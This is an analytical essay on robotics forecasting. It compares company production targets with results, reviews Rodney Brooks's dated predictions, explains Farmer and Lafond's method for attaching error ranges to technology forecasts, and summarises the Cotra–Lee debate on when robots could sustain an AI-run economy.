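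The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected self-driving cars to provide about 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from well under 1% at the end of 2024. According to Portfolio.hu, the panel's median expert generally expects much less progress than the heads of leading AI laboratories do. The ride-hailing forecast is for a navigation milestone with a clear measure, but reaching it would give little indication of when robots will be able to fold clothes.

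### Forecasts that have fallen due

Companies' production targets are easier to score. Foundation said it would build 10,000 robots by the end of 2026, and by September it had deployed about ten. A company can build robots without deploying them, but Foundation's factory could make only 300 to 500 a year. Even if it had run at full capacity every year since the company was created in 2024, it would have made at most 1,500 by the end of 2026. In a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, the chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said many of the earlier goals were "pretty ambitious".

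Tesla has missed several targets for Optimus. In July 2024, Elon Musk said the company would make a small number of useful humanoids for its own factories in 2025, and hoped to make large numbers for other companies in 2026. Tesla later set a target of 10,000 robots for 2025, but made only several hundred. In January 2026, Musk said that Optimus was not yet doing a significant amount of work in Tesla's factories.

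AgiBot did meet its target of making up to 5,000 robots in 2025, reaching that number in December. It had already built about 1,000 when the year began, so it was forecasting a fivefold increase from a working production line, whereas Foundation and Tesla still had to create one.

Sceptics have also been wrong. State of AI predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off, but it rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025. Figure accounted for $675 million of the 2024 total and over $1 billion of the 2025 total, but investment in other companies also rose, from about $0.7 billion to nearly $2 billion. State of AI concluded that it had wrongly assumed the lack of a product customers wanted would limit funding. It now recommends that forecasters say whether they are predicting technical ability, repeat orders, the economics of each robot or investors' appetite.

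The blogger Jacob Rintamaki wrote in *The One Nine Thesis* that robots' manipulation of objects "could be" as fast as a person's and at least 90% reliable in general use by the end of 2026. He argued that developers could improve robots in many ways at once, using simulation, internet video, recordings of people, teleoperation and more computation while the robot works. 1X had trained a model on only 900 hours of first-person video and 70 hours of teleoperation, and he thought companies could increase some of these amounts more than 100-fold within the year.

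Companies have indeed gathered far more data than that, and some robots have reached human speed or 90% reliability at particular jobs. Figure's humanoid sorted packages almost as fast as an intern, and Generalist reported 99% success on tasks its robots had practised. But Figure's robots completed only 56% of attempts in unfamiliar homes, and nobody has shown 90% reliability across a broad range of new tasks. Rintamaki admitted that existing tests were too primitive for rigorous measurement of general reliability. The claim is also hard to refute because it says only that robots "could be" this capable, though the stronger claim that they would reach this level looks wrong.

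| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: laundry folding at a shop employee's standard | 50% chance by early 2022 | Not achieved by February 2026 |
| State of AI: humanoid investment trails off | 2025 | Roughly doubled |
| Tesla: 10,000 Optimus robots | End of 2025 | Several hundred |
| AgiBot: up to 5,000 robots | End of 2025 | About 5,000 |
| IFR: factory robots installed | 2025 | Forecast about 4% too low |
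| Foundation: 10,000 robots | End of 2026 | About ten deployed by September |
| Rintamaki: 90% general reliability at human speed | End of 2026 | Not shown in any broad test |

The list is too short and selective to give an average error. Writers tend to remember spectacular misses, and the IFR made its forecast in September 2025, when most of the year had passed, so its task was easy. Still, the two forecasts that came close were both based on machines already in regular production.

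Companies also have reasons to announce targets they may miss. A high number can attract investors and engineers, and a supplier may expand only if it expects large orders. It is therefore safer to treat a start-up's target as a best case. Existing factory capacity and paid orders are better evidence of the likely result.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot and former head of MIT's AI laboratory, has kept one of the longest public records of robot forecasts. On 1 January 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and space travel, and he has reviewed them every January since. Many were predictions that an event would not happen before a given year.

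He expected the first laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any American home, including steps and clutter, no earlier than 2026. He expected an expensive commercial version no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. For a robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle into a house, his earliest dates were 2025 for a demonstration and 2028 for deployment. He expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and hoped they would be by 2040.

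When Brooks published his January 2026 scorecard, none of these had clearly arrived early. His record is better than Tesla's, but his forecasts were also easier to get right. A prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2030 can fail only if it happens before then. If Brooks had written 2100 each time, he would have had a perfect score without telling readers when to expect anything. The 2040 date for hands is more informative because it could prove either too early or too late.

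In the 2026 scorecard, Brooks added that the dexterity of robots in practical use would remain far below that of human hands beyond 2036. Clara Collier, the interviewer in Cotra and Lee's debate, summarised his argument by saying that robots lack even the touch sensors to record the data that human dexterity depends on. If he is right, even millions of hours of video will leave out the touch data that matters most. Collier also gave a counterargument, that robots can use different senses from people, as self-driving cars use lidar to make up for the weaknesses of cameras. Brooks's forecast would be wrong if, before 2036, a robot hand matched people at a wide range of everyday tasks in ordinary workplaces, whatever sensors it used.

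### How to attach an error to a date

Few of these forecasters say how large an error they expect. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, who also co-wrote the study of wartime production, developed a way to calculate the expected error. They took price records for 53 technologies, made forecasts from many points in the past using only the earlier data, and compared the forecasts with later prices.

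Their method treats the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount, μ, plus a random surprise. If y is the logarithm of today's cost, the forecast for τ years ahead is y + μτ, and its standard error is:

standard error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the standard deviation of the yearly surprises, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate μ. The first term under the square root, τ, accounts for surprises accumulating. The second, τ²/m, accounts for the chance that the estimated trend is wrong. An error in the trend matters more when forecasting further ahead and less when the record is longer.

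Suppose a robot costs $20,000, its price has been falling by 10% a year, and K is 0.15. The last two figures are close to those Farmer and Lafond found for solar panels. The central forecast for the robot's price in five years is about $11,800. The table shows how the range around that forecast depends on the length of the price record.

| Yearly changes in the record | 95% range after five years |
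|---|---|
| 3 | $1,100 to $125,000 |
| 10 | $4,700 to $30,000 |
| 30 | $5,600 to $25,000 |

The ranges allow for K also being an estimate, which is why three yearly changes are almost useless. The ranges are still too narrow, because Farmer and Lafond found that good and bad years tend to come in runs, so errors build up faster than the simple formula implies. Their correction would widen the ten-change range to about $3,500 to $40,000.

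Few robot measurements have a long enough record to forecast from. IFR's count of factory robots goes back decades, as do prices for batteries, computer chips and industrial arms. But the average price of an arm can fall because buyers choose smaller models, even if no model gets cheaper. IFR has counted household robots for many years, but from a changing sample of suppliers. Denain and Rivière's humanoid figures run only from 2022 to 2025, which gives three yearly changes.

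Forecasts of reliability would be even less accurate. Waymo's average distance between disengagements more than doubled in 2020 and then fell by nearly three-quarters in 2021. Estimated from those two changes, K would be about 1.5, and a forecast one year ahead would typically be off by a factor of more than four. No public series follows the same manipulation tasks for ten years. The trend for language models controlling robot arms covers about three months. Its score also cannot pass 100%, so a random walk without a ceiling would not suit it even if the series were longer.

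The method also assumes that future surprises will resemble past ones. A sudden wave of orders like the one in Denain and Rivière's scenario would change the trend, so a range calculated from earlier years could be far too narrow. Farmer and Lafond's formula is therefore most useful for the cost of machines and parts that are already in mass production. For a threshold such as general household work, it mainly shows that the existing data give little support for a precise date.

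### What would change the optimists' and sceptics' minds

Cotra and Lee forecast when AI could maintain and expand itself, including its factories, mines and power plants, if every human died. This milestone is much more distant than useful household robots. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach it within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

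Cotra's main reason is that she expects general training to make AI capable of physical work, as it did with software. Language models learned to write essays, answer questions and program at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad mix of text. She expects companies to also train AI on valuable physical jobs, such as those in chip factories. She also allows for a route without humanoids, in which a highly intelligent AI invents some new biological or microscopic technology.

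Lee expects specialized machines to outcompete humanoids. For most jobs, he says, a simpler robot can do 90% of the work more cheaply, and a person can bring it the parts. As machines improve, people's share of each job might shrink to 1% without disappearing. People would still be needed at every mine and telephone pole, so he doubts that a few thousand could keep an AI-run economy going. If he is right, robots could become very useful long before they could work without people.

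Cotra and Lee each named evidence that would count against their views. Cotra would push back her dates for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years. She would also expect robots to take over more tasks in chip and power production, and wants someone to count how many people that production still needs. Lee said a rapid increase in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. He would also watch their cost and how easily people could repair them.

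Humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were about four to five times those of a year earlier, so a simple count already goes against Lee. But many humanoids still go to laboratories and showrooms, so a fairer test would count the ones still doing paid work after a year, along with the hours people spent repairing and supervising them. Figure's results in unfamiliar homes support Cotra's forecast so far, although the robots still failed nearly half the time. Neither she nor Lee said how much progress, or how many robots, would be enough, so in 2028 both could claim that the same figures proved them right.
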